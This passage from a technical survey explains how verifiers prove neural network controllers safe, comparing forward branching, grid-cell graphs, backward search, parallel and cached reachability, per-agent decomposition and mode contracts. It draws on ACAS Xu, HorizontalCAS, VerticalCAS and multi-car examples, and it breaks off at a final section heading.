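The condition about the time interval also matters. If the second aircraft always decides 0.4 seconds after the first, the verifier can stop the flow at both instants in each period. If the offset is unknown, its reachable sets have to cover every possible switching time. For example, an intruder flying at 600 feet per second could change from strong right to strong left at the start of a one-second period or at the end. After that period, the two cases differ by 6 degrees in heading and about 31 feet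 sideways.

### When separate analyses are enough

The verifier needs the product only if the agents affect each other or their starting states are linked. Two copies of the point on a line show the difference.

The first point starts between 0.2 and 0.9, and its network switches commands at 0.5. The second is the same system moved 3 units to the right, so it starts between 3.2 and 3.9 and its network switches at 3.5. Each network takes only its own point's position as input, and the control period is 0.2. Neither point leaves its starting range, so the two are always at least 2.3 apart.

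Two separate analyses are enough to prove this. When agents don't read each other and can start in any combination, the joint reachable set at each instant consists of all combinations of their separate reachable states. If each analysis cuts its sets at the decision boundary, it has four pieces after two periods, so the two have eight in total. Analyzing the product would produce 16 pairs of pieces without proving anything more.

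The comparison has to use both agents' positions at the same instant. With a control period of 1, a point that starts at 0.2 moves to 1.2 and back. A copy that starts 0.5 to its right moves in step with it, from 0.7 to 1.7 and back. Their ranges overlap between 0.7 and 1.2, but the points are always 0.5 apart.

Now suppose each point's decisions depend on the other's position. At each decision, the points move apart if the gap between them is less than 1 and toward each other otherwise. The period is again 0.2 and both move at speed 1, so the gap changes by 0.4 per period. The left point starts between 0 and 0.3 and the right one between 1.1 and 1.4, so the initial gap is between 0.8 and 1.4. Suppose a gap below 0.5 is dangerous. The actual gap always stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so the system is safe.

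Separate analyses can't prove it, because without the other point's position, each has to allow both commands at every decision. Under these analyses, the left point could be at 0.5 and the right one at 0.9 after one period, a gap of only 0.4.

The product automaton contains the missing information, but the verifier can still lose it by analysing each network over the whole initial box. It then finds two possible commands for each point and combines them into four joint commands. Two of these, with both points moving left or both moving right, are spurious. Discarding them isn't enough, because moving the whole box under "toward each other" again reduces the gap to 0.4.

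The verifier has to cut the box where the gap equals 1. This cut is slanted in the plane of the two positions, and the smallest box around the piece with the larger gaps is still the original box. Boxes around the two positions therefore fail even with the cut. The cut works if the verifier uses the gap itself as the variable, because it then splits an interval at 1. ACAS Xu's relative coordinates have the same advantage for two aircraft.

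Verse had a similar difficulty with the braking vehicles, because it encloses each vehicle's states in a separate box. The actual smallest separation is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres. Verse could guarantee 11.13 metres for two vehicles, 7.70 for three and 4.26 for four, while JuliaReach guaranteed about 11.9 in each case. Each additional vehicle lowered Verse's guarantee by about 3.4 metres. At that rate, a fifth would lower it to about 0.8 metres, below the required 1 metre. By the formula above, Verse would have reached only 16 of 243 joint modes with five vehicles. For this system, the bounds are likely to become too loose to prove the required separation long before the number of modes becomes a problem.

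### ACAS Xu in Verse

The program that Puthumanaillam and colleagues built from Verse and nnenum keeps a queue of entries, each holding the two aircraft's sets of states, their current commands and the time. For each entry, it computes the next second of motion, checks safety and finds the possible advisories. It then adds one entry for every combination of the two aircraft's commands.

In principle, this queue can handle two equipped aircraft. In the experiments, however, the intruder always flew with "clear of conflict", so only five joint modes were possible instead of 25, and all the branching came from the ownship's network.

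Both scenarios began with the aircraft roughly 50,000 feet apart and the ownship somewhere on a line 2,000 feet long.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship speed, feet per second | 148 | 690 |
| Intruder speed, feet per second | 579 | 1,147 |
| Simulated time | 96 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Result | No computed set crosses the intruder's path | About half of the computed sets cross it |

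Puthumanaillam and colleagues judged the first scenario safe and the second potentially unsafe, but crossing the intruder's path is a rough test of safety. Two aircraft can cross the same point at different times without danger. They can also come within 500 feet without their paths crossing, so the first result doesn't by itself rule out a near mid-air collision.

The guarantee is also weaker than a proof. Verse used simulations to estimate how quickly neighbouring trajectories spread apart, and such an estimate is correct only with high probability. The sensor model adds normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so no bounded set can cover every possible measurement.

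Over horizons this long, a second network could greatly increase the number of branches. With a branching factor of 1.1, 96 decisions produce about 9,400 branches. If the intruder also had a network with that branching factor, the two together would produce about 89 million. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report neither the number of branches nor the running time, so we can't tell from their study how close the method came to its limits.

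### Several learned controllers

None of the experiments with Verse and ACAS Xu described here combines two networks that each choose discrete commands. Some of Verse's drone scenarios contain neural networks, but they only steer a drone along its track. Ordinary Python code chooses the track, and so determines the mode.

Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) come closer in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, since all their agents have learned controllers. They trained the agents to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a collision-avoidance algorithm that chooses a velocity rather than one of a few discrete commands. Their method does most of its calculations in advance for each pair of agents, and they tested how it scales with up to ten agents.

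Verifying agents in pairs would also reduce the number of modes when commands are discrete. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and with five commands per agent each pair has 25 joint modes, for a total of 1,125 instead of 9,765,625. But two aircraft that avoid each other when alone may turn toward each other to avoid a third. Proofs for the pairs cover the whole group only if each proof allows for every command that the other agents could cause the pair to choose.

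## Can dividing the state space or working backwards avoid the tree of branches?

A forward analysis follows every sequence of commands separately unless the verifier merges its boxes. The verifier can avoid this by dividing the state space into fixed cells, so that all paths entering a cell continue as one. Another way is to step backwards from the collisions, following only commands that the network would have given.

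### The cell method

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cut the state space into boxes, or cells, before the analysis begins. They then build a graph and search it:

1. For each cell and each previous command, a network verifier lists the commands that the network could choose somewhere in the cell.
2. For each command on the list, the method bounds the states that the system can occupy one period later. It draws an arrow to every cell that overlaps these bounds.
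3. Starting from the initial cells, the method follows the arrows one period at a time. It stops when it reaches a dangerous cell or when the set of reached cells no longer changes.

If the set stops changing and contains no dangerous cell, the system is safe at every later decision too, because following the arrows again adds no new cells.

The example of the point on a line illustrates the saving. The point moves 0.2 per period, right if it is below 0.5 and left otherwise. Suppose the cells are 0.3 wide.

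| Cell | Possible commands | Range one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Right | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Right, left | 0.5 to 0.8; 0.1 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Left | 0.4 to 0.7 |

Every range in the last column lies between 0 and 0.9, so a point that starts between 0.2 and 0.9 never leaves these three cells. By contrast, the whole-set tree for this system grew to more than 150,000 boxes. Cutting the sets at 0.5 is still more precise than using the graph.

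With *N* cells and *P* commands, the graph has at most *NP* combinations of cell and previous command. Each has at most *P* next commands, so there are at most *NP*² cases to examine, however many periods the system runs. For five advisories, that is at most 25 cases per cell.

The main weakness of this method is the number of cells. With 100 intervals per variable, three variables give a million cells and five give 10 billion. Larger cells reduce the number but add false arrows. For example, the cell from 0.6 to 0.9 has an arrow to itself, so a path in the graph can stay there forever, although the real point leaves within two periods.

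This matters when proving that a system eventually reaches a goal. Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier paper, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, proves this for MountainCar by splitting cells until none leads to itself. The final grid had 341,523 cells. ReluVal found 344,127 possible commands, or about 1.008 per cell, so very few cells contained a decision boundary. ReluVal took 73 seconds, compared with almost 16 hours for Reluplex. Testing 100 random points per cell took 173 seconds and missed one command.

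### HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to two open-source systems that they had modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS issues the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu, and VerticalCAS issues nine advisories about climbing and descending. Researchers still use both as test cases, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks.

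HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 nodes. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, leaving the intruder's two position coordinates and its relative heading as the three continuous variables. They trained the networks on Cartesian coordinates because polar coordinates would have made the bounds on the aircraft's motion much looser.

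The grid had 74.1 million cells. Checking five advisories in every cell for all 40 networks required 14.8 billion queries, which took ReluVal 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds per query. The set of reached cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation, and the analysis guaranteed a horizontal separation of at least 1,046 feet. This proves HorizontalCAS safe at every decision if the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the assumed rates.

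The proof failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary slightly, because the graph then contained a path to a collision. They retrained the networks to issue turn advisories more readily, and the new networks tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second. The method also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, because the approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could. With position errors of up to 5%, the network analysis took about 100 times as long, and many cells allowed both strong left and strong right turns. The graph then contained paths on which the controller kept reversing the turn until the aircraft collided. None of these failures shows that the aircraft could actually collide.

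VerticalCAS was easier to verify. For an intruder in level flight, the proof took 653,600 cells and 5.54 CPU-hours, and it still held when the ownship's vertical acceleration could vary by 5 feet per second squared in either direction. Reluplex had taken 175 CPU-hours on an earlier version with 3.65 million cells.

If pilots could take up to three seconds to respond, the network might reverse its advisory while the pilot was still following an old one, and the graph again contained collisions. A rule against reversing the advisory more than once restored the proof.

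Such an analysis treats every permitted acceleration as possible, however unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) therefore looks for probabilistic guarantees, using networks based on VerticalCAS.

Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, show how much cell size matters. They studied networks for an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a version for small drones, again at fixed speeds. A grid of 6.86 million cells was too coarse to prove safety. With 34.6 million cells, the analysis proved a separation of 1,000 feet, and the average time per network rose only from about three hours to four. The same analysis guaranteed only 781 feet for the original score table, so compressing the table into networks did not reduce the separation the method could prove.

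A proof for one set of networks does not cover similar networks. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) applied their method VerSAILLE to larger VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 nodes. For intruders in level flight, they proved the networks safe for unlimited time in two of the eight cases, where the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other six cases were unsafe. In one example, the network switches from advising a climb to advising a descent, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

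Teuber and colleagues used different networks from Julian and Kochenderfer, and they checked every state in a region where an existing safety proof applies. Julian and Kochenderfer followed only the states reachable in their graph from the start of an encounter.

### The time between decisions

Clavière and colleagues object that a study using the cell method examined only separate instants, and that the method analyses the whole state space, including states the system never reaches. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) raises the related objection that the solvers used to study such networks don't support continuous dynamics.

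For HorizontalCAS, a short calculation covers the times between decisions. The distance between the aircraft can change by at most 200 + 185 = 385 feet per second, and every instant lies within half a second of a decision. If the aircraft are at least 1,046 feet apart at every decision, they are never closer than about 853 feet, well above the 500-foot limit. At Clavière and colleagues' speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, the same argument would require a separation of 1,150 feet at each decision.

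More frequent decisions leave shorter gaps, but they make the cell method less precise. Suppose a point on a line moves 0.02 per period. A cell 0.3 wide still overlaps its neighbour after each move, so in the graph the point can advance a whole cell per period, 15 times as far as it really can.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this effect on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a formula converts the estimates into a steering angle. After dividing the state space into 16,384 cells, they calculated the share of it from which the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway.

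| Decisions per second | Share verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |

For continuous control, the method replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. The formula has to hold wherever the aircraft can go during one time step, so the method checks that the computed states stay inside the formula's region throughout the step. If they don't, it enlarges the region and tries again. Although the controller acts continuously, the method rounds the computed states outward to whole cells only once per step.

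The 84% figure is not yet fully proven. For about 80% of the cells, alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute that the error margins were wide enough. They confirmed most of the rest, but in a few cells the network's output exceeded the margin by about 5%. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the verified share to 83%.

A linear formula suits a steering angle that changes gradually, but it can't represent a jump from weak left to strong right. For controllers that hold each command for a full period, the correction is simpler: the verifier can enclose the motion over the whole period for every cell and command, then check the enclosure for collisions, as the forward loop does.

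### Rounding the state and stepping backwards

Bak and Tran change the controller to make it easier to analyse. Before each decision, the controller rounds the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to a grid, and the network receives only the rounded values. The aircraft still move continuously, but every state in a grid box leads to the same command, so the verifier can run the network once per box instead of bounding its scores over a set of inputs.

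The search starts from the collisions. By symmetry, Bak and Tran could place the intruder at the origin, flying due east. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collisions divide into:

- 4 squares for the ownship's position
- 11 bands for its speed and 12 for the intruder's
- 240 intervals for the ownship's heading
- 5 advisories that could have been in force
- 2 cases for vertical motion, with the aircraft at the same altitude throughout or losing vertical separation at the moment of collision.

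Multiplying these numbers gives 1,267,200 starting partitions. For each partition, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It moves the set back one second under the advisory in force. This gives all the states from which that advisory leads into the partition.
2. It considers each of the five advisories that could have been in force before that, since the earlier advisory determines which network made the decision.
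3. It runs that network on every grid box that overlaps the earlier set, and keeps a box only if the network chooses the advisory used in step 1.
4. If a kept box lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, outside the system's range, the algorithm has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.
5. Otherwise, it repeats the procedure from the kept states. If it kept every box, it continues with the whole set. If not, it cuts the set along the grid and continues with the kept pieces.

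A branch ends when the algorithm keeps no boxes. If every branch from every partition ends without reaching a valid start, the rounded system is safe.

Suppose positions from 1 to 1.2 are dangerous for the point on a line, which starts between 0.2 and 0.9. If the last move was to the right, the point came from between 0.8 and 1. The network picks left there, so this branch ends. If the last move was to the left, the point came from between 1.2 and 1.4, and before that from between 1.4 and 1.6. This branch moves away from the starting states forever, so the search needs an outer limit. Bak and Tran note that endless paths are possible in principle for ACAS Xu, but they encountered none.

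### Why the backward steps are exact

The equations of motion contain sines and cosines of the heading, but they become linear if the velocity components *p* and *q* replace the heading and speed. While the ownship turns at a constant rate *c*, its position and velocity follow:

- *x′ = p* and *y′ = q*
- *p′ = −cq* and *q′ = cp*.

If *A* is the matrix of these equations, one second of motion multiplies the state by the matrix exponential *e^A*. Moving back one second multiplies it by *e^(−A)*, which always exists. A star set stays a star set under this multiplication, and the step adds no extra states. The only over-approximation comes from the starting partitions, which have to enclose curved ranges of velocity in shapes with straight edges.

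Backward analysis is usually harder for neural controllers. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm computes the backward reachable set directly, so it encloses the set in a box. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) over-approximates the set of states that may reach a target and under-approximates the set of states that must reach it. Bak and Tran avoid these approximations because their equations do not include the network. They need only the network's outputs at a finite number of points.

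The backward search is still a tree, with up to five earlier advisories at each step, but running the network removes most of the candidates. Each combination of state and advisory has exactly one successor, and one second of flight doesn't change the volume of a set of states, so each combination has about one predecessor among the five candidates on average over the whole state space. The average should be lower near a collision if the controller usually steers away from danger.

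Cutting the sets creates extra branches. In one illustration, the network gives the required advisory in eight of nine grid boxes. The algorithm then continues with eight separate pieces, although three convex pieces would cover the same states. In *CAREER*, a project that began in 2023, Bak plans to investigate non-convex set representations.

### The soundness and completeness theorems

By the soundness theorem, if the algorithm reports every partition safe, the rounded system has no path from a valid start to a collision. If there were such a path, its last state would lie in one of the partitions. The exact backward step would include the state before it, and running the network would confirm the advisory, so the algorithm would keep that state. The same argument applies to every earlier state, so the algorithm would have reached the start and reported the path.

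Whenever the algorithm finds a path to a collision, Bak and Tran run the original system, without rounding, from the path's starting state. If no collision occurs, they make the grid finer and repeat the search. The completeness theorem states that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system avoids collisions or with a collision in the original system.

To see why, suppose all the starting states in a small ball follow the same commands to a collision. The backward and forward steps are invertible, so the ball becomes a region with positive volume among the collisions. If the partition is fine enough, one of its cells fits entirely inside that region, and any path traced back from that cell leads to a real collision. If no such ball exists, the argument relies on the limited precision of computer numbers and could require an impractically fine grid.

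Neither theorem guarantees a proof for the original system. Near a decision boundary, the original network may choose a different command from the one it chooses for the rounded state, and the two trajectories then separate. Teuber and colleagues therefore describe the rounded system as a surrogate. The proof would apply directly if engineers built the rounding into the deployed controller. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification, with a usually small loss of performance.

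### The results for ACAS Xu

| Ownship speed, feet per second | Intruder speed, feet per second | Starting partitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 1,267,200 | Collisions in the original system, usually within a minute |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 3.7 million | Rounded system safe, proved in about 32 minutes |
| 200 | 185 | 38,400 | Rounded system safe, proved in 60.6 seconds |

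The second and third rows use a finer position grid of 250 feet. When Bak and Tran lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision in the original system, at 964.1 feet per second. When the aircraft lost vertical separation, they were 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit.

The last row uses the speeds from the HorizontalCAS study but the larger ACAS Xu networks. Bak and Tran's server had 128 virtual processors, so 60.6 seconds is at most about 2.2 processor-hours, roughly a hundredth of the 227 CPU-hours used for HorizontalCAS. However, their proof covers only the rounded system, not the original networks as the HorizontalCAS proof does.

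In one of the collisions, the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114. The aircraft start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude. If the ownship kept flying straight, the intruder would cross behind it and pass about 4,260 feet away. But when they are about 54,500 feet apart, the network advises weak right. Over the next 54 seconds, right-turn advisories turn the ownship almost 90 degrees and bring it back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

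Another collision involves a much slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder is directly behind the ownship, and the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The actual direction barely changes, but the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision.

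Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each kind of vertical motion. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, or about one in 88,000 encounters, and 0.07 when their vertical separation changed, or about one in 21 million. No same-altitude simulation produced a collision with an intruder slower than 927.6 feet per second, so the simulations missed cases like the one at 390 feet per second.

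The analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors have no noise, and that the ownship obeys each advisory exactly and at once. The collisions are stronger evidence against the networks because they occur even under these favourable conditions. The safety proofs, however, hold only under these assumptions.

The proofs also check for collisions only once per second, so they could miss one that begins and ends between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the initial sets, a standard technique, could extend the method to continuous time.

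### Why the ACAS Xu results do not conflict

Clavière and colleagues proved 90.3% of their initial states safe, while Bak and Tran found collisions in the same networks. The two studies cover different encounters. Clavière and colleagues fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second. In the four collisions that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the ownship and intruder speeds are 140 and 1,113; 114 and 1,100; 964 and 1,198; and 111 and 390 feet per second, so the proof does not cover these collisions.

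The encounters also begin differently. Clavière and colleagues start with the intruder 8,000 feet away and "clear of conflict" as the current command. In the collision from behind, the ownship has been turning right for more than 45 seconds by the time the intruder is that close. Even if the speeds were identical, the initial state would differ, and a different network would choose the next command.

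Only Clavière and colleagues' model includes the one-period delay, so a collision in one model might not occur in the other. The unproved 9.7% could still contain real collisions.

### Adding a second equipped aircraft

Neither study gives the intruder its own controller, but the structure of each method allows a rough estimate of the effect of adding one.

With the cell method, HorizontalCAS would keep its three continuous variables and 74.1 million cells. Listing the second aircraft's possible advisories would roughly double the network analysis, to about 450 CPU-hours. The graph would have to record both aircraft's previous advisories, which makes 25 combinations per cell instead of five. Each combination could have up to 25 joint successors instead of five, so the graph could have up to 25 times as many transitions. If almost every cell allowed only one advisory per aircraft, as in MountainCar,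 the factor would be closer to five.

Bak and Tran's method would need five times as many starting partitions, about 6.3 million on the coarse grid. At each backward step, the algorithm would run five networks for each aircraft and keep the combinations in which both advisories match. The motion would stay linear because each aircraft's turn rate is constant within a period. Each combination of state and joint advisory would still have about one predecessor on average. If the branches stayed as short as before, the work would grow about five- to tenfold, and the 32-minute proof would take roughly three to five hours. The second network's decisions would also cut the sets into more pieces, which could make the proof take longer.

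A third aircraft would require far more computation for both methods. It adds three continuous variables, so a grid as fine as the one for HorizontalCAS would have about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ cells. The backward search would no longer start from a small set, because a collision between two aircraft does not restrict where the third one is. On the coarse grid, the third aircraft's possible positions, headings and speeds alone would multiply the number of starting partitions by about 170 million.

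## What reduces the cost when agents and switches multiply?

Adding a third equipped aircraft makes both the cell method and the backward search impractical. Suppose an analysis of *q* decisions takes *c·b^q* seconds, where *b* is the branching factor. Other techniques try to reduce this time by lowering the constant *c* or by slowing the exponential growth.

A lower constant helps less as more agents branch. In the Verse experiments below, the largest speed-up from parallel computing is 6.28-fold. If *b* is 1.1, this speed-up allows about 19 more decisions in the same time. With three such agents branching independently, the joint factor is 1.331 and the gain is six decisions. With ten agents, the gain is fewer than two.

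| Technique | Effect on the growth | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel branches | Lowers the constant only | A tree with many branches |
| Reuse of earlier results | Lowers the constant only | A similar earlier run |
| One analysis per agent | Can make the cost roughly linear in the number of agents | Agents that depend on few others |
| Contracts between modes | Removes the growth from one mode to the next | Small regions to which the system returns |
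| Symmetry | Removes up to *n*! equivalent cases for *n* agents | Identical agents |
| Solver encodings | Leaves the worst case exponential | Piecewise-linear motion |

### Building branches in parallel

Separate branches of Verse's tree don't affect each other, so several processor cores can work on them at once. *Parallelization and Incremental Algorithms in the Verse Hybrid System Verification Library* (Zhu, 2023) adds this to Verse using Ray, a framework for parallel computing in Python. The main program takes a symbolic state from a queue and sends it to another core. That core follows the branch until an agent can change its mode, then returns the reachable set and the new symbolic states, which the main program adds to the queue. Sending data between cores takes time, so each core gets a stretch of the branch rather than a single time step. The cores may finish in any order, but the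 tree is the same as when one core does all the work.

Zhu tested the method mainly on cars crossing a four-way intersection. The first four rows below show verification runs with two lanes in each direction, and the last shows a thermostat model.

| Scenario | Transitions | Final branches | Serial, seconds | Parallel, seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cars | 5 | 2 | 19 | 23 | 0.84 |
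| 6 cars | 20 | 6 | 92 | 48 | 1.92 |
| 7 cars | 91 | 20 | 524 | 121 | 4.32 |
| 9 cars | 91 | 20 | 670 | 155 | 4.32 |
| Thermostat | 877 | 512 | 274 | 49 | 5.65 |

The speed-up depends on the number of branches. With only two, starting the extra processes takes more time than it saves. Adding one car can also outweigh the speed-up. In the table, the parallel run with seven cars took longer than the serial run with six. The eighth and ninth cars added no transitions, so the running time rose only moderately.

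The abstract of Zhu's thesis reports that the running time fell from 30 minutes to 8.5 in a scenario with 12 agents and 133 transitions. It describes this as a computation of reachable sets, but the matching times appear among the simulation results, where each car starts from a single state, so that run does not verify behavior over a range of starting states. The intersection runs that did compute reachable sets stopped at nine cars because larger ones would have taken hours. *Parallel and Incremental Verification of Hybrid Automata with Ray and Verse* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger reachability analysis, with 20 agents and 399 transitions, that took 35 minutes on eight cores and about 3 hours and 40 minutes in the serial version.

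The cars at the intersection follow hand-written rules. A car switches lanes when another car is close ahead and a neighbouring lane is free. If both neighbouring lanes are free, it may choose either, so the rule itself creates branches. The parallel method would work equally well with neural controllers, since each core could also analyse the networks for its own branch. But it would add little to the ACAS Xu analysis by Clavière and colleagues, because they could already keep all 24 cores busy with separate starting cells.

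### Reusing earlier results

Engineers often verify a scenario, adjust it and verify it again. Zhu's incremental algorithm caches the results of the first run. Each cache entry records a starting set *X*, a joint mode, the states reachable before the next change of mode, and the symbolic states that follow. A later run that reaches a set *X′* in the same joint mode can reuse the entry if *X′* lies inside *X*. The stored result contains everything reachable from *X′*, because every trajectory from *X′* is also a trajectory from *X*.

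A reused result can be looser than a new one. For the point on a line, which switches commands at 0.5, a cache entry for the range 0.2 to 0.9 lists both commands. If a later run reaches only 0.2 to 0.4, the point can only move right, but reusing the entry would add a spurious move left.

Containment is enough to reuse a cache entry when only the starting states change. A changed decision rule needs another check, because the stored successors depend on the old guards and may lack a jump that only the new rule allows. Zhu's proof relies only on set containment and doesn't address this case.

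Zhu ran pairs of similar scenarios with seven cars, three of which avoided collisions, and timed the second run of each pair.

| Change before the second run | Serial, seconds | Parallel, seconds | Parallel with cache, seconds | Cache hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 383 | 106 | 24 | 100% |
| One car's starting state | 202 | 100 | 83 | 89% |
| One car's decision rule | 334 | 153 | 148 | 73% |

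The cache helped a lot only when nothing had changed. After a change to one car's rule, it saved only 3% over the parallel algorithm, even though 73% of lookups succeeded. Each entry covers all seven cars together, so if one car is in a new position, the verifier must recompute the motion of all of them. Zhu suggests recomputing only the agents that a change affects.

The cache also doesn't reduce the number of branches, because the algorithm still adds every stored successor to its queue. The verifier would save more work by discarding any set that lies inside one it has already explored in the same mode with at least as much time remaining, since the larger set covers everything the smaller one can reach. Removing identical boxes, the simplest form of this check, eliminated nearly all the work for the point on a line.

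### Reachable sets learned from simulations

Faster exploration doesn't strengthen the guarantee for each branch. In these experiments, Verse treats an agent's motion as a black box, running a simulator without using the equations behind it. DryVR uses sample trajectories to estimate how quickly neighbouring trajectories spread apart, and NeuReach trains a network on such samples. In both cases, a trajectory unlike the samples may leave the computed set.

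Zhu's correctness proof assumes that every computed set contains all reachable states. If each set does so only with high probability, the chance of an error grows with the number of sets in the tree. Suppose a tree has 400 sets, about as many as the scenario with 399 transitions, and each has a 99% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are correct is less than 2%. For 99% confidence in the whole tree, each set would need about a 99.9975% chance of being correct.

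Li and colleagues note that Verse could replace these statistical methods with one based on the equations whenever the equations are available. They are available for ACAS Xu, because each advisory fixes the aircraft's turn rate and motion at a constant turn rate has an exact formula.

### One analysis per agent

*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) avoids analysing all agents as one large system. The method requires linear dynamics in discrete time. Each agent's next state may depend only on its own state, its own control input and its neighbours' states. Its networks may read only its own state and those of its neighbours.

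At each step, the method takes one box for the agent and one for each neighbour. It then solves optimisation problems that bound the agent's next state in every direction. The new boxes are the inputs for the next step, so no calculation includes the whole group.

The main test was a platoon of vehicles in which each vehicle observes only the one in front. The authors compared their method with an existing one that treats the platoon as a single system.

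| Vehicles | One analysis per vehicle, seconds | One joint analysis, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 75 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 563 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 3,637 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 41,025 |

For five vehicles, the separate analyses were almost 2,000 times as fast and gave the same bounds. Running time grew roughly linearly with the number of vehicles. This works partly because each vehicle's state includes the error in its distance to the vehicle ahead, so the safety condition involves only one vehicle's variables. Using the gap as a variable helped in a similar way with the two points in an earlier section.

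The networks in this study output a continuous acceleration, so the joint analysis was slow because its optimisation problem was large, not because of joint modes. Gates and colleagues do not treat discrete commands, but the idea can be extended to them. For each aircraft, the verifier could keep one box per command and represent each neighbour by a single box that covers all its commands. Ten ACAS Xu aircraft would then need at most 50 boxes at a time, compared with 9,765,625 joint modes.

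This extension would be sound, but it would lose information about which commands occur together. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, one flying north and the other south. If both turn left, one moves west and the other east, and they separate. They also separate if both turn right. But if one turns left and the other right, both move to the same side and stay on a collision course. If separate analyses show that each aircraft could turn either way, they have to include this combination, even if the networks never choose it.

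The method also helps less when many agents interact. In a dense encounter, every aircraft may be a neighbour of every other, so each separate analysis again involves the whole group. Decomposition therefore suits platoons better than crowded airspace.

### Contracts between modes

Decomposition can also divide an analysis over time. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, applied this idea to a simulated model racing car. The tracks consist of five types of segment: straight stretches, 90-degree turns to either side, and 120-degree turns to either side. Each type is a mode with a pre-region, where the car enters, and a post-region, where it leaves. The proof has two parts:

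1. From every state in a mode's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall.
2. Every state in a post-region lies in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

If every initial state also lies in a pre-region and reaching a post-region always triggers the next mode, the car can safely complete any sequence of segments. The proof covers all of the approximately 9.8 million sequences that ten segments of five types can form, without enumerating them.

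The car has no map, so it measures distances to the walls with 21 laser rays. A network called the mode predictor uses these distances to choose the controller for the current segment. This choice is discrete, although the selected controller steers continuously. The rays reach only five metres, so a sharp turn can at first look like a straight stretch. The proof allows for such mistakes because it covers the predictor together with all the controllers it might select.

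Branches still multiply within a segment because the predictor may select different controllers and a ray may hit different walls, and the verifier has to follow each case separately. Ivanov and colleagues divided the pre-region for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Depending on the turn, the pieces averaged 7 to 15 branches and 6 to 12 hours of verification, but some had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. If each piece occupied one core, the four turns required about 36,500 core-hours in total, or 19 days on the 80-core machine.

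Most of this computation comes from the added uncertainty about when the controller notices a new segment. The controller takes a measurement every 0.1 seconds, so the car may travel up to 24 centimetres into the segment before the controller notices it. When the researchers ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough, and the total fell to about 208 core-hours.

With about ten branches per turn, analysing ten turns in a row could produce 10¹⁰ branches. Contracts avoid this growth because the verifier analyses each type of turn only once, however long the track is.

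The method depends on the car returning to a small region at the end of every segment. The pre-region that the researchers' algorithm found was only 8 centimetres wide and allowed headings within about a third of a degree. They trained the controllers to return the car to such a region, changing the training rewards three or four times until the proof succeeded. The ACAS Xu networks are already trained, and an aircraft avoiding a collision has no comparable region to return to after each advisory.

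Contracts can also connect agents that act at the same time. Suppose the contract for each of two aircraft is that it won't turn right in a head-on encounter as long as the other hasn't done so earlier. The verifier can then analyse each network against an intruder restricted to the remaining commands. Each decision relies only on the other aircraft's earlier decisions, so the argument isn't circular and the guarantee extends from one period to the next. This replaces the product of the two networks with two smaller analyses, but someone has to find a contract that both networks satisfy.

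### Interchangeable agents and proofs for any number

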